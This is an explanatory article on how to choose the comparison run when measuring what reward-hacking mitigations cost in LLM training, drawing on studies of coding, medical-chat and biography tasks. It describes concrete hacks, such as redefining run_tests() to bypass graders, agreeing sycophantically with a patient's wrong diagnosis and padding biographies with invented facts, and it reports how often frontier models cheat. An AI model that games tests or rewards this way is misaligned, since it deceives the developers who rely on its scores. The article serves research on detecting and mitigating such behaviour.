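# Choosing the comparison condition when measuring the cost of reward-hacking mitigations

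## Reward hacking, its mitigations and the usual comparison runs

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's attempts and a training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models have several ways to suppress it, nearly all of which interfere with learning by taking away reward, discarding attempts, changing the prompt or blocking part of the update. This can leave the model worse at the intended task. To measure how much worse, a developer needs a second model for comparison. The usual choice is a model trained without the flaw, but it is hard to be sure that the training was otherwise the same.

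### How training comes to reward a hack

The coding task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) shows the mechanism. It uses medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. Each prompt contains a problem, such as finding the median of two sorted arrays, and a note that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A grading program then runs the problem's unit tests, which check the code's output on known inputs. An attempt earns 0.5 points if it is valid Python and another 3.0 if it passes every test, so a correct solution earns 3.5.

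The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same prompt, by computing an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Wong and colleagues ran 400 of these steps, each using 256 attempts across 16 prompts.

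If an attempt defines its own function named `run_tests()`, the grader runs that function instead of the original. The replacement can be empty, or it can print the test values without comparing them with anything. This kind of weakness is called a loophole, and a training environment (the prompts, the grader and the reward together) that contains one is called a hackable environment.

An invented example shows why the model learns the trick. If 3 of the 16 attempts solve the problem, 12 fail, and 1 fails but overwrites the tests, then four attempts have a reward of 3.5 and twelve have 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30. The three solutions and the hack all get an advantage of +1.73, so the update strengthens the hack as much as each correct solution. On a problem that is too hard for the model, where 15 attempts fail and one hacks, the hack gets an advantage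 of +3.87. This fits the results Wong and colleagues got without any countermeasure, where every run on their standard, hard set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

An attempt can both solve the problem and overwrite the tests. Wong and colleagues classify such an attempt as correct with an attempted hack, and use "reward hacking" only for attempts that pass their own tests but fail the real ones.

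The pattern has a general definition, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave in 2022. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which training uses. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies (ways of behaving) π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward:

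J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three rooms but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. In the coding task, the proxy reward is the result of whichever `run_tests()` the grader runs, and the true reward is the result of the original tests. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every randomised policy is available, any proxy is hackable, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward or a proxy that ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does. The theorem covers only whether some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so whether training finds such a change is an empirical question.

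The proxy is unreliable once a model hacks, so researchers need a true score that measures performance on the intended task and gives no credit for the hack. In the coding task, Wong and colleagues disable the loophole and count how many attempts at 238 held-out problems pass all the original tests.

Reward hacking also occurs in the most capable commercial models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code, though the same models disavowed such strategies when asked. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 figures from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan. Agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 18.6% with Google's Gemini 4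 Hydrogen and 62.8%, the highest rate, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured rates of roughly 10% and 30%, respectively, on a different benchmark.

### Mitigations

A mitigation is any change to training or the environment meant to prevent reward hacking. Several mitigations depend on a monitor, a classifier that flags suspected hacks. The monitor may be a second language model that reads each attempt, a "probe" that checks the trained model's internal activations for signs of hacking, or a simple rule.

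The most direct way to use a monitor is to subtract a penalty from the reward for flagged attempts. With a penalty of 3.0 in the coding task, a flagged hack earns 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure. Even an imperfect monitor can make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 on average, against about 1.25 for an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success. The same honest attempt would earn 1.55 on average without a monitor, so false alarms reduce its reward by 0.3.

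Screening uses the same flags to exclude attempts from the training update, so a flagged hack brings neither reward nor punishment. It also excludes good solutions that the monitor flags by mistake, and the model learns from fewer attempts.

Inoculation prompting does not require a monitor during training. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the hack, then removes the instruction at deployment. The hope is that a model that hacks because of the instruction will not learn to hack without it.

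Gradient routing confines what the model learns from flagged hacks to parameters that the developer can remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that adds two sets of neurons to the model. Flagged attempts update only the "forget" set, all other attempts update both, and the developer deletes the forget set after training. The monitor never changes the reward, so an undetected hack receives no more reward than a detected one, whereas under a penalty it would receive more.

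The remaining option is to harden the environment by repairing it so that the hack stops working. For the coding task, this could mean running the tests in a separate process that the model's code cannot reach. NIST, the US standards institute, writes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from converging on unintended solutions. Wong and colleagues likewise regard monitoring as no substitute for careful environment design. But a developer can close only the loopholes that somebody has noticed, which is why the other methods exist.

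### The four usual arms

Researchers who test a mitigation usually compare four models, each from a different arm (condition) of the experiment.

| Arm | Training environment | Mitigation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | none | the starting level |
| Unmitigated | hackable | none | whether hacking emerges, and what it does to the true score |
| Mitigated | hackable | yes | the condition under test |
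| Clean reference | without the loophole | none | what training achieves when there is nothing to hack |

Wong and colleagues use all four comparisons, under slightly different names. Each provides information that the others don't. Without the unmitigated arm, a low rate of hacking in the mitigated model is weak evidence that the mitigation worked, since the model might never have found the hack. On the easier problems, four in ten unmitigated runs did not end in hacking. The model's score before training provides a floor. If the mitigated model scores no higher, it may have avoided the hack, but it has learned nothing useful.

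Neither of these two arms shows how much the mitigation reduces performance. Hacking can lower the unmitigated model's true score, because training keeps reinforcing attempts that do not solve the problem. A mitigated model could therefore beat it comfortably even if the mitigation prevented half of what the model might have learned. The developer needs to compare the mitigated model with one that learned the task undisturbed, which the clean reference arm provides. Wong and colleagues' conclusion that no intervention fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance requires some such standard of undisturbed performance.

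### The run that did not happen

The cost of a mitigation involves a counterfactual, an outcome that would have occurred under a different condition. Suppose a developer trains a model in the hackable environment with a penalty and measures its true score. The counterfactual is the true score that the same training would have produced with no hack to exploit and no penalty. One run cannot provide both scores, because it either had the loophole and the penalty or did not. Similarly, nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

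Unlike a medical researcher, a software developer can restart from the same initial parameters, order of problems and random numbers with one condition changed. But once the change affects a single attempt, that attempt affects the update, the updated model writes different attempts, and the two runs drift apart partly by chance. Researchers therefore repeat each arm with several seeds (a seed fixes the random ordering and sampling of one run) and compare the averages. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds per arm.

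Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the arms, and the clean environment may differ from the hackable one in more than the loophole. All three environments that Wong and colleagues built show how easily this happens. In the coding task, they create the loophole by adding the phrase about `run_tests()` to the problem description, so the two models train on different prompts. The prompts differ by only a few words, and the difference may well be harmless, but comparing the two arms cannot confirm that.

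Their second environment is a medical chat in which the hack is sycophancy, agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The hackable and clean versions differ more here than in the first environment. The hackable version appends a leading question to every patient's message, and the reward gives half credit for agreeing with the patient when the answer is wrong. Half of the leading questions point to the correct diagnosis, which makes the task easier regardless of any opportunity to hack. The researchers then measure performance on messages without leading questions, which only the clean model was trained on.

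In the third environment, the model writes short biographies, and the hack is to pad them with invented facts. Both versions use the same prompts but different rewards. The hackable version counts the amount of detail twice, while the clean version weights detail, correctness and quality equally. That equally weighted sum is also the main measure of performance, so the clean model, unlike the mitigated model, trains directly on the score researchers later use to judge it.

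Ward and colleagues ran into a related problem in an arithmetic task where the model can tamper with the code that checks its answer. To make hacking impossible in their clean test version, they removed that code and the solution template from the prompt. Their method also trains the mitigated model on a second, hack-free set of coding problems alongside the main task, so it gets practice that a plain run on the main task does not include.

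Suppose a clean model solves five percentage points more problems than a mitigated one. The mitigation may have caused the whole gap, or differences in prompt, reward or difficulty may have caused part of it. Conversely, if models learn the task less well in the clean environment, the clean model will be too weak a baseline, and a mitigation that reduced performance will appear to have had no effect.

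## Defining the cost as a difference between two training runs

To decide how much of such a gap the mitigation caused, a developer first needs a precise definition of its cost. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a suitable notation. It assigns an outcome to every condition a researcher could have chosen, including the counterfactual ones, and calls these values potential outcomes. Let Y(h, x, m) be the true score that a model reaches after training, averaged over many seeds, where:

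- h is 1 if the environment contains the loophole and 0 if it does not
- x stands for all other features of the environment, such as its prompts, its problems and the rest of its reward
- m is 1 if the developer applies the mitigation and 0 otherwise

Some mitigations alter the environment too. The extra instruction in inoculation prompting, for example, counts as part of m because it is part of what the developer wants to test.

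### The naive cost and the target cost

The mitigated model's score is Y(1, x_hack, 1), where x_hack describes the hackable environment. The usual comparison subtracts this from the score of a model trained in the clean reference environment, whose other features are x_clean:

naive cost = Y(0, x_clean, 0) − Y(1, x_hack, 1)

The loophole, the other features and the mitigation all differ between these two terms. To find out what the developer loses by training with a loophole and a mitigation, instead of with no loophole, x has to stay the same:

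target cost = Y(0, x_hack, 0) − Y(1, x_hack, 1)

The first term is now the score of a model trained in a patched twin, a clean environment identical to the hackable one in everything except that the hack no longer earns reward. Adding Y(0, x_hack, 0) to the naive cost and subtracting it again gives:

naive cost = [Y(0, x_clean, 0) − Y(0, x_hack, 0)] + [Y(0, x_hack, 0) − Y(1, x_hack, 1)]

The first bracket is the environment difference, which is unrelated to the mitigation, and the second is the target cost. The equation is plain arithmetic, so it holds however the two environments differ.

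Suppose the clean reference model solves 24% of the held-out problems, the model from the patched twin solves 21%, and the mitigated model solves 19%. The naive cost is 5 percentage points. Three of those points come from the difference between the environments, perhaps because the clean environment had clearer prompts, so the target cost is 2 points. A developer willing to accept a loss of up to 3 points would reject the mitigation based on the naive cost but accept it based on the target cost.

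The naive cost can also understate the target cost. If the clean environment had been worse for learning and its model had solved only 18%, the environment difference would be −3 points and the naive cost −1. The mitigation would then seem to improve the model, even though the target cost would still be 2 points. In general, the naive cost has the wrong sign when the environment difference has the opposite sign to the target cost and is larger in magnitude.

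A difference in environment can realistically change scores by a few points. Wong and colleagues trained models on coding problem sets of equal size but different difficulty, then tested them all on the same problems. Even among runs that ended in hacking, models trained on the easy set scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the hard set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easy set, so part of that gap may be because hacking did less damage there. Still, problem difficulty is only one feature of x.

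*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same three researchers, contains a negative naive cost. They trained models in the coding environment with a penalty or with screening, using error-free labels of which attempts were hacks, and both sets of models outscored the clean reference. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that the clean models might also have been trying to define test functions, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. A negative environment difference could also explain the result, since the clean prompts did not mention a test function. The explanation matters because the post also concludes that a model can match the clean reference even with an imperfect monitor. If the clean reference scored too low, a model could match it even though the mitigation had reduced its performance.

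The environment difference matters less when a developer only wants to choose between mitigations. If both run in the same hackable environment and the developer compares both with the same clean model, the environment difference adds the same amount to each naive cost and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, a second mitigation that scored 17% would have a naive cost of 7 points and a target cost of 4, making it 2 points worse than the first on either measure. The environment difference can still undermine claims that a mitigation costs nothing, that it costs a particular amount, or that it costs less than one from a different environment.

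The target cost itself combines two effects, because a mitigation can disturb learning and can also let some hacking through. The performance that a mitigation costs even when there is no hack to prevent is its overhead:

overhead = Y(0, x_hack, 0) − Y(0, x_hack, 1)

Suppose a model trained in the patched twin with the mitigation on scores 20%. The overhead is then 1 point. The other point of the target cost appears only when the loophole is present, for instance because the model spends part of its training on hacks the monitor misses. Reducing false alarms would lower the overhead, and catching more hacks would lower the rest.

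### Other baselines and the decisions they help with

Other comparisons besides the patched twin are also sensible. The table adds three more invented scores to the example: 12% before training, 10% for the unmitigated model, and 20% for the best alternative the developer would actually use.

| Comparison model | Its score | Mitigated model (19%) relative to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | +7 points | whether to use the new model or keep the old one |
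| Unmitigated | 10% | +9 points | whether to apply the mitigation, if training in the hackable environment will go ahead anyway |
| Patched twin | 21% | −2 points | whether repairing the loophole is worth the effort |
| Clean reference | 24% | −5 points | whether to move training to the clean environment |
| Best realistic alternative | 20% | −1 point | which of the available options to choose |

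The same mitigated model is therefore 9 points better or 5 points worse, depending on the baseline. The gain over the unmitigated model equals the damage that unchecked hacking does to the true score, minus the target cost:

Y(1, x_hack, 1) − Y(1, x_hack, 0) = [Y(0, x_hack, 0) − Y(1, x_hack, 0)] − target cost

In the example, hacking lowers the score by 11 points and the mitigation has a target cost of 2 points, so the gain over the unmitigated model is 11 − 2 = 9 points. A much worse mitigation, with a target cost of 9 points, would leave the model at 12% and still beat the unmitigated model by 2 points.

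The naive cost is the right measure for a developer who could move training to the clean environment, with its different prompts and problems. That developer is choosing between two complete training setups and doesn't need to know which feature causes the gap. But many developers can't make that move. Researchers can produce a clean environment because they added the loophole themselves, whereas a company that already had a clean version of its environment would have little reason to train in the hackable one.

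Comparing against the best realistic alternative measures what economists call opportunity cost, the value of the best option given up. The alternative might be a different monitor, a repaired environment or a shorter training run. In *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered the hack after roughly 80 to 100 of 200 steps, so stopping before that point would have been one alternative. Wong and colleagues report that the trained model solved 12.7% of the coding problems with the language model Qwen3 235B as the judge and 19.4% with the more capable GLM 5.1. For a developer who could afford either judge, the cost of choosing Qwen3 235B was 6.7 percentage points, whatever the clean model scored.

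AI researchers often call the performance lost by making a model safer an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". These terms cover much more than reward hacking and do not specify a baseline. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang et al., 2022) used "alignment tax" for a drop on public language benchmarks relative to GPT-3, its starting model. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu, Ilhan et al., 2025) compared reasoning models before and after safety training and found that they became safer but worse at reasoning. A before-and-after comparison suits these cases because the model already had the relevant abilities when safety training began. A reward-hacking mitigation, however, usually operates during the same training that teaches the task. Before that training, the model has not yet learned what the mitigation might prevent it from learning, so a comparison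 with that earlier model can easily miss the cost.

### How the baseline changes published results

The coding results of Wong and colleagues show that a before-training baseline can hide a large loss. Their starting model solved roughly 12% of the test problems, and the model trained with a penalty from the Qwen3 235B judge solved 12.7%, so by this baseline the mitigation did no harm. But the clean reference model scored far higher, and the mitigated model had gained almost nothing from 400 steps of training. Most of the runs with this judge also ended in hacking, so the loss includes damage from hacks that the penalty did not prevent.

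Their medical-chat result looks much better. The best intervention with a probe reduced the rate of sycophantic hacks by 22.4 points, to about the clean model's level, and reduced performance by only 1.2 points. The best intervention with a judge achieved a similar reduction in hacking and had no effect on performance. Both performance figures, however, are relative to the unmitigated model. The cost relative to the clean model would be:

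1.2 points + (clean model's score − unmitigated model's score)

Wong and colleagues give the two scores in the bracket only in a chart, so their stated result does not show whether this cost is above, below or equal to 1.2 points. If the clean model scored 4 points higher than the unmitigated one, the cost would be 5.2 points. If it scored 2 points lower, the mitigation would appear to have improved the model by 0.8 points. An earlier workshop paper on the coding and medical tasks, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reports that its best interventions achieved performance comparable to that of models trained in the non-hackable environment. This suggests a small gap, although "comparable" could still mean a difference of a point or two.

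Even the clean comparison would not isolate the target cost here, because only the clean model trains on messages like those in the test. The improved interventions also include a switch to easier training problems, so the 1.2 points may combine a larger loss from the probe with a gain from the easier problems.

In the biography task, whether the mitigation seems to raise or lower performance, and by how much, depends on the baseline. Performance is the sum of scores for detail, correctness and quality, minus a small deduction for overly simple text. The model with the best judge intervention scored 1.25, compared with 0.96 before training and 1.46 for the unmitigated model. The clean model's three scores add up to 1.40, which the deduction would lower slightly (it was about 0.04 for the model before training and 0.02 for the judge-monitored one). The mitigation therefore seems to raise performance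 by 0.29 relative to the model before training, but to lower it by 0.21 relative to the unmitigated model and by between 0.11 and 0.15 relative to the clean model. The unmitigated model scores highest because the total rewards detail whether or not it is true. That model scored 0.96 for detail and only 0.11 for correctness, so much of the apparent cost of 0.21 is the loss of invented facts.

Research on new monitors also commonly uses unmitigated training as the comparison. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes. Their monitor reads the model's internal activations. Flagged passages incurred a penalty, and heavily flagged answers lost their reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero over 720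 training steps across three seeds, and the final models solved more held-out problems without hacking than either the models trained without the monitor or the original model.

This is good evidence that a developer who has to train in that environment should use a monitor. In the notation above, the damage from hacking was larger than the cost of the mitigation. The result puts no useful upper limit on the target cost, because the main experiment has no arm with the loopholes closed. The experiment does include a realistic alternative, a simpler linear probe, which performed about as well as the more elaborate monitor. For someone deciding whether to build the elaborate one, that comparison matters more than the one with unguided training.

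Some papers do not state the baseline. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested mitigations on agents in video games, simulated robots and other small environments. Their combined method reduced the frequency of hacking by 54.6%, with what they call a 9.1% performance overhead. They report the increase in computing time separately, as 6.7%. They do not state what the 9.1% loss of performance is relative to. Elsewhere they write that agents kept 82–97% of "original performance", which suggests a comparison with the same agents before mitigation.

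If so, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which score they used. In their simulated robot task, hacking raised speed by 78% and lowered precision by 43%. A mitigation that stopped the hack would slow the robot down, which would look like a cost if performance were measured by speed, even if the robot now did exactly what its designers wanted. The 9.1% is also not an overhead as defined above, because measuring overhead would require running the mitigation in an environment with no hack to prevent.

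### When "the same environment without the loophole" is ambiguous

The target cost depends on Y(0, x_hack, 0), which may not be a single number. There may be several ways to remove a loophole, and models trained on the resulting versions may reach different scores.

In the coding task, a developer could run the tests in a separate process or have the grader reject any attempt that defines its own `run_tests()`. Either patch would stop the hack from raising the reward. But an attempt that solves the problem and also overwrites the tests would earn the full 3.5 points under the first patch and at most 0.5 under the second. In *Steering RL Training*, about 14% of the unmitigated models' answers were correct but also defined a test function.

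The biography task leaves even more room for choice. Wong and colleagues closed the loophole by removing the double weight on detail, which also halves the reward for true details. They could instead have kept the double weight and counted only facts that the grader could verify. Both changes would discourage making up details, but the second would probably train a model to write longer and more informative biographies.

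In medical chat, it is unclear which feature is the loophole. Half of the leading questions suggest the correct diagnosis, and a model gets half credit for agreeing with a patient who is wrong, so a model that always agrees earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. Removing the half credit would lower this average to 0.5, but agreeing would still be a useful shortcut, because the untrained model answers at most about a quarter of these questions correctly. To remove the shortcut, the developer would also have to change the leading questions, which are part of x in the notation.

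A stricter grader, too, may do more than close the loophole. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) grades the same code with a leaky grader and a strict one. A submission that passes the first and fails the second looks like a hack, but the strict grader may also fail submissions for reasons unrelated to the known exploits. The study therefore counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if its code also contains one of those exploits. Training the comparison model with such a strict grader would both close the loophole and make the task harder.

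Epidemiologists have long debated a similar problem. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, pointed out that diet, exercise and surgery can affect mortality differently even when they produce the same weight loss. They concluded that "the effect of obesity" is too vague to estimate until researchers specify an intervention. Such estimates assume consistency, which means that the outcome observed in someone who received a treatment equals that person's potential outcome under the treatment. This makes sense only if the treatment has one version or all its versions lead to the same outcome. VanderWeele (2009), in *Concerning the Consistency Assumption in Causal Inference*, treated the second condition as a separate assumption, which he called treatment-variation irrelevance.

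*Causal Inference under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2013) showed that a comparison can still be meaningful when versions of a treatment differ. The comparison then estimates the effect of a particular mixture of versions, such as the mixture in the study population. A reward-hacking experiment with one clean arm contains only one version, so its result applies to the patch that those researchers chose. Another team's patch might give a different cost for the same mitigation, even if neither team made a mistake.

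Not everyone accepts that causal questions need such well-defined interventions. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, objected that the requirement would rule out legitimate questions about causes that nobody knows how to manipulate. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or Is It the Soda?*, argued that obesity can have a meaningful effect even if no one can change it directly, and that knowing this effect helps to predict what practical policies would do. Descriptions of interventions are also never complete. If the intervention is exercise, for example, one can always ask what kind and at what time of day. Hernán (2016), in *Does Water Kill?*, accepted this and asked only for enough detail that experts see no important vagueness left.

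The objection about causes that nobody can manipulate is weak for training environments, because they are software and a developer can write each patch and train a model on it. Hernán's standard is also easier to meet here than in medicine, because the code specifies exactly which attempts earn what reward. The developer still has to choose between reasonable patches, but can report which one the comparison used or, with enough computing power, try more than one. If the separate-process patch led to a score of 21% and the ban on redefining `run_tests()` led to 20%, the 19% model would have a target cost of 2 points or 1 point depending on the patch, and training with more seeds would not resolve the difference.

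## Training in a clean environment as the reference

An experiment with a single clean arm measures the naive cost but can't split it into the target cost and the environment difference. Readers can still sometimes guess the sign of the environment difference, because researchers usually describe their environments in enough detail to list what changes along with the loophole. Each change might make the clean model better or worse than a model from the patched twin.

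The three pairs of environments from Wong and colleagues suit this exercise well. The researchers tuned the training settings on the coding task and then kept them fixed in every environment and arm, apart from length limits and the number of steps. The difference between the clean and unmitigated arms in each pair is therefore the environment.

### Coding: one phrase in the prompt

The coding pair is the closest match of the three. Wong and colleagues took medium and hard LeetCode problems, removed those that Qwen3-4B already solved in all 16 attempts, and split the remaining 1,230 into 992 for training and 238 for testing. Both arms train on the same 992 problems, with the same points for valid code and passed tests. The 400 steps cover the training data about six and a half times.

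The arms differ in whether the model's own `run_tests()` function replaces the grader's and whether the prompt mentions that function. *Steering RL Training*, which used an earlier version of this environment, confirms that the clean runs had neither the loophole nor any mention of an evaluation function.

The untrained model solves about 12% of the test problems, and in *Steering RL Training* it hacked, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training, the unmitigated models hacked in about 79% of their answers, while the clean models stayed near 0%. Another 14% of the unmitigated models' answers were correct but also defined a test function, and the remaining 7% may or may not have been correct, so between 14% and 21% were correct in total. These answers came from prompts with the loophole present, so the range is not a true score, but it suggests that hacking had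 mostly stopped the models from improving and had not yet made them much worse than before training. In the later experiments, which ran twice as long, the clean model's true score was far above the untrained model's 12%, but Wong and colleagues show it only in a chart.

No arm kept the phrase and closed the loophole, so the effect of the phrase itself on learning can only be inferred, and it could bias the comparison in either direction. A model whose prompt mentions `run_tests()` may use part of its limited answer length on test code, even if the grader ignores that code. The patched twin would keep this distraction and the clean version removes it, which would make the clean score too high. But a reminder that tests will follow might also lead to more careful solutions, and then the clean score would be too low. If the final test prompts omit the phrase, as the clean training prompts do,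 the clean model also has the advantage of being the only one trained on prompts of exactly that form. This advantage is probably small, because the prompts differ by only one short phrase.

It now looks unlikely that the clean models in *Steering RL Training* were also wasting effort on test functions, which would have biased the comparison. For the later paper, Wong and colleagues had a language model check samples of answers for dozens of textual features, including commentary on the test function, such as a note that it is optional or only a skeleton. This commentary appeared in 37.4% of the hacks from unmitigated runs and in 0.5% of the clean models' answers. If clean models comment on the test functions they write as often as hacking models do, only a little over 1% of their answers contain such a function, too few to lower the clean score noticeably.

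The clean reference is a much worse match when a loophole needs more material in the prompt. *Steering RL Training* also tried two loopholes in which the prompt contained a test function with the first ten unit tests, and the model could tamper with them. Because models sometimes left the supplied function out of their answers, the researchers added a reward for including it. Compared with the clean reference, these models had up to ten examples of correct output for every problem, wrote longer answers and trained on a different reward. Both loopholes appeared to change performance drastically, although the researchers ran each only once. Some of that change may come from hacking and some from the other differences, and comparison with the clean reference cannot show how much comes from each.

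### Medical chat: different messages and different rewards

The medical environment uses patients' questions and physicians' answers from the website iCliniq. A judge model compares each answer from the trained model with the physician's. In the clean version, an answer consistent with the physician's gets 1 point and any other answer scores 0. Both arms train on the 1,000 hardest questions in the training pool, of which the untrained model gets about 25% right.

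The hackable version uses leading questions and gives half a point for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. For example, a patient might ask which everyday habits harm the teeth. The correct leading question suggests that smoking and nail biting do, and the incorrect one suggests that smoking strengthens the gums. The hackable and clean versions therefore differ in their prompts, the information those prompts contain, and how often an attempt earns any reward.

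Wong and colleagues do not give the untrained model's test score in their text, but their description of the data allows an estimate. The untrained model got 25% right on the hardest 1,000 of the 2,377 training questions and 56% on the easiest 1,000. Its rate on the other 377 must lie between those figures, so its average over all the training questions was between 38% and 43%. The 662 test questions passed the same difficulty filter, so its test score was probably similar. The effect of training on sycophancy is easier to establish. The best mitigations cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the clean model's level, so the unmitigated models must have hacked about that much more often than the clean ones.

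Suppose the patched twin keeps the leading questions but removes the half point. The clean model would then score higher than a model trained in the twin, because only the clean model trains on messages like those in the test and has to find every diagnosis itself instead of sometimes repeating the patient's.

A third difference works in the opposite direction. When all 16 attempts in a GRPO group earn no reward, the group's only effect is a mild pull back towards the original model. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, all 16 attempts fail with probability 0.95^16, or about 44%, so the clean model would learn nothing from almost half of its groups on that question. If the message contains the right diagnosis, most groups will include some correct answers, and the update reinforces them. The model may pick up some medical knowledge this way that it would rarely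 have found on its own.

The first two differences probably matter more. The patient offers no diagnosis in the final test, so a habit of repeating the patient's diagnosis is useless there. The clean score is then too high and the naive cost overstates the target cost, but no arm of the experiment tests this judgement about mechanisms.

### Biographies: a different objective

The biography pair avoids all of these problems because both arms use the same 1,496 training prompts and differ only in the weight on detail. But this makes the loophole itself a change in what the model should aim for, and the clean version may not have closed it.

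The detail score is the number of checkable claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1. The correctness score is the fraction of those claims that the person's Wikipedia article supports. Take an invented biography with six claims, three of them supported, and add one made-up fact:

detail: 6/15 → 7/15, a gain of 0.067

correctness: 3/6 → 3/7, a loss of 0.071

With double weight on detail, the made-up fact raises the reward by about 0.062. With equal weights, it lowers the reward by about 0.005, so the clean version works as intended for a single made-up fact. But the clean version rewards adding more than one. A second made-up fact brings the equally weighted sum to 0.908, above the original 0.900, and padding the biography to 15 claims brings it to 1.20.

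A third component, a quality score from a judge model, reduces the benefit of padding without removing it. On the clean version's own reward, the unmitigated models score 1.46 and the clean models just under 1.40, so the clean models would have earned more by padding. Apparently none of the ten clean runs switched to it. If one had, its detail score would have been about 0.6 above the others, and the standard error of the average would have been around 0.06, rather than the 0.02 that Wong and colleagues report.

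The model in the clean arm therefore had less incentive to hack and did not hack, but hacking would still have earned reward. If other researchers reuse the clean environment with a larger model or a longer run, the model might learn padding, and the "clean" reference would then be a hacking model with a high score.

The direction of the bias is unclear because the published results don't show which of two effects is larger. Training directly on the test score favours the clean model. But a patch that kept the double weight and counted only supported claims might well produce models that beat 1.40, in which case the clean reference is too weak.

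### A reference trained on another task

In these three pairs, the clean and hackable versions at least share a task. The main task of Ward and colleagues is Countdown, the arithmetic task in which the model combines given numbers into a target number and can tamper with the checking code. Their only hack-free training run uses LeetCode problems instead, the same ones that gradient routing uses alongside Countdown, so no arm trains on Countdown without the loophole.

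Ward and colleagues included this arm to test whether the extra LeetCode practice explained the gains from gradient routing, and it serves that purpose well. Training on LeetCode alone improved Countdown performance only slightly. Gradient routing raised Countdown performance from the starting model's 60.2% to 79.2% with the LeetCode problems and 77.8% without them, so the extra practice explains little of the improvement.

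However, the arm would be a poor clean reference. The results on three tests show the effect of using it as one. HumanEval is a set of short Python exercises, and the LeetCode figures are the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Test | Starting model | LeetCode only | Gradient routing | Apparent cost of gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.2 | slightly higher | 79.2 | large and negative |
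| HumanEval | 60.5 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 6.2 points |
| LeetCode | 28.7 | 46.4 | 31.3 | 15.1 points |

Gradient routing seems to either improve the model greatly or lower its score by 15 points, depending on the test. We can't learn much about gradient routing from either result, because each model does best on what it practised most. This is obvious here because the tasks have different names. The same effect would be much harder to notice if the clean environment were a slightly different mix of coding problems.

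A subtler version of this mistake is to train the reference only on the prompts in the original environment that can't be hacked. Those prompts can cover different material from the hackable ones. Ward and colleagues also built six toy tasks for a very small language model, SmolLM2-135M, in which only about half of the prompts are hackable. In the addition task, the hackable prompts are the sums greater than 1,000, so a reference trained on the other half would almost never practise a four-digit answer. In the task about cities, the hackable questions are about the Americas, so the reference would learn only about the rest of the world.

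### The differences side by side

The table lists the differences for each pair. "Too high" means that the clean model probably scores higher than a model trained in a patched twin would, which makes the naive cost too high as well. The differences come from the researchers' descriptions. The directions of bias are inferences, and only the LeetCode-only arm has published scores that directly support them.

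| Hackable environment | Intended difference | Other differences in the clean reference | Likely bias in the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, overwriting the tests | the model's own test function no longer counts | no phrase about `run_tests()` in the prompt | unclear, probably small |
| Coding, tests in the prompt | no test code to tamper with | no example tests, shorter answers, no reward for returning the supplied code | unclear, possibly large |
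| Medical chat | no half point for agreeing with a patient who is wrong | no leading questions, so no hints; training messages match the test | probably too high |
| Biographies | detail counts once instead of twice | clean reward is also the test score; less incentive to add true facts; padding still pays | unclear |
| Countdown, with the LeetCode-only arm as reference | no checking code to tamper with | a different task with different problems | far too low on Countdown, too high on LeetCode |

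### When the clean reference is good enough

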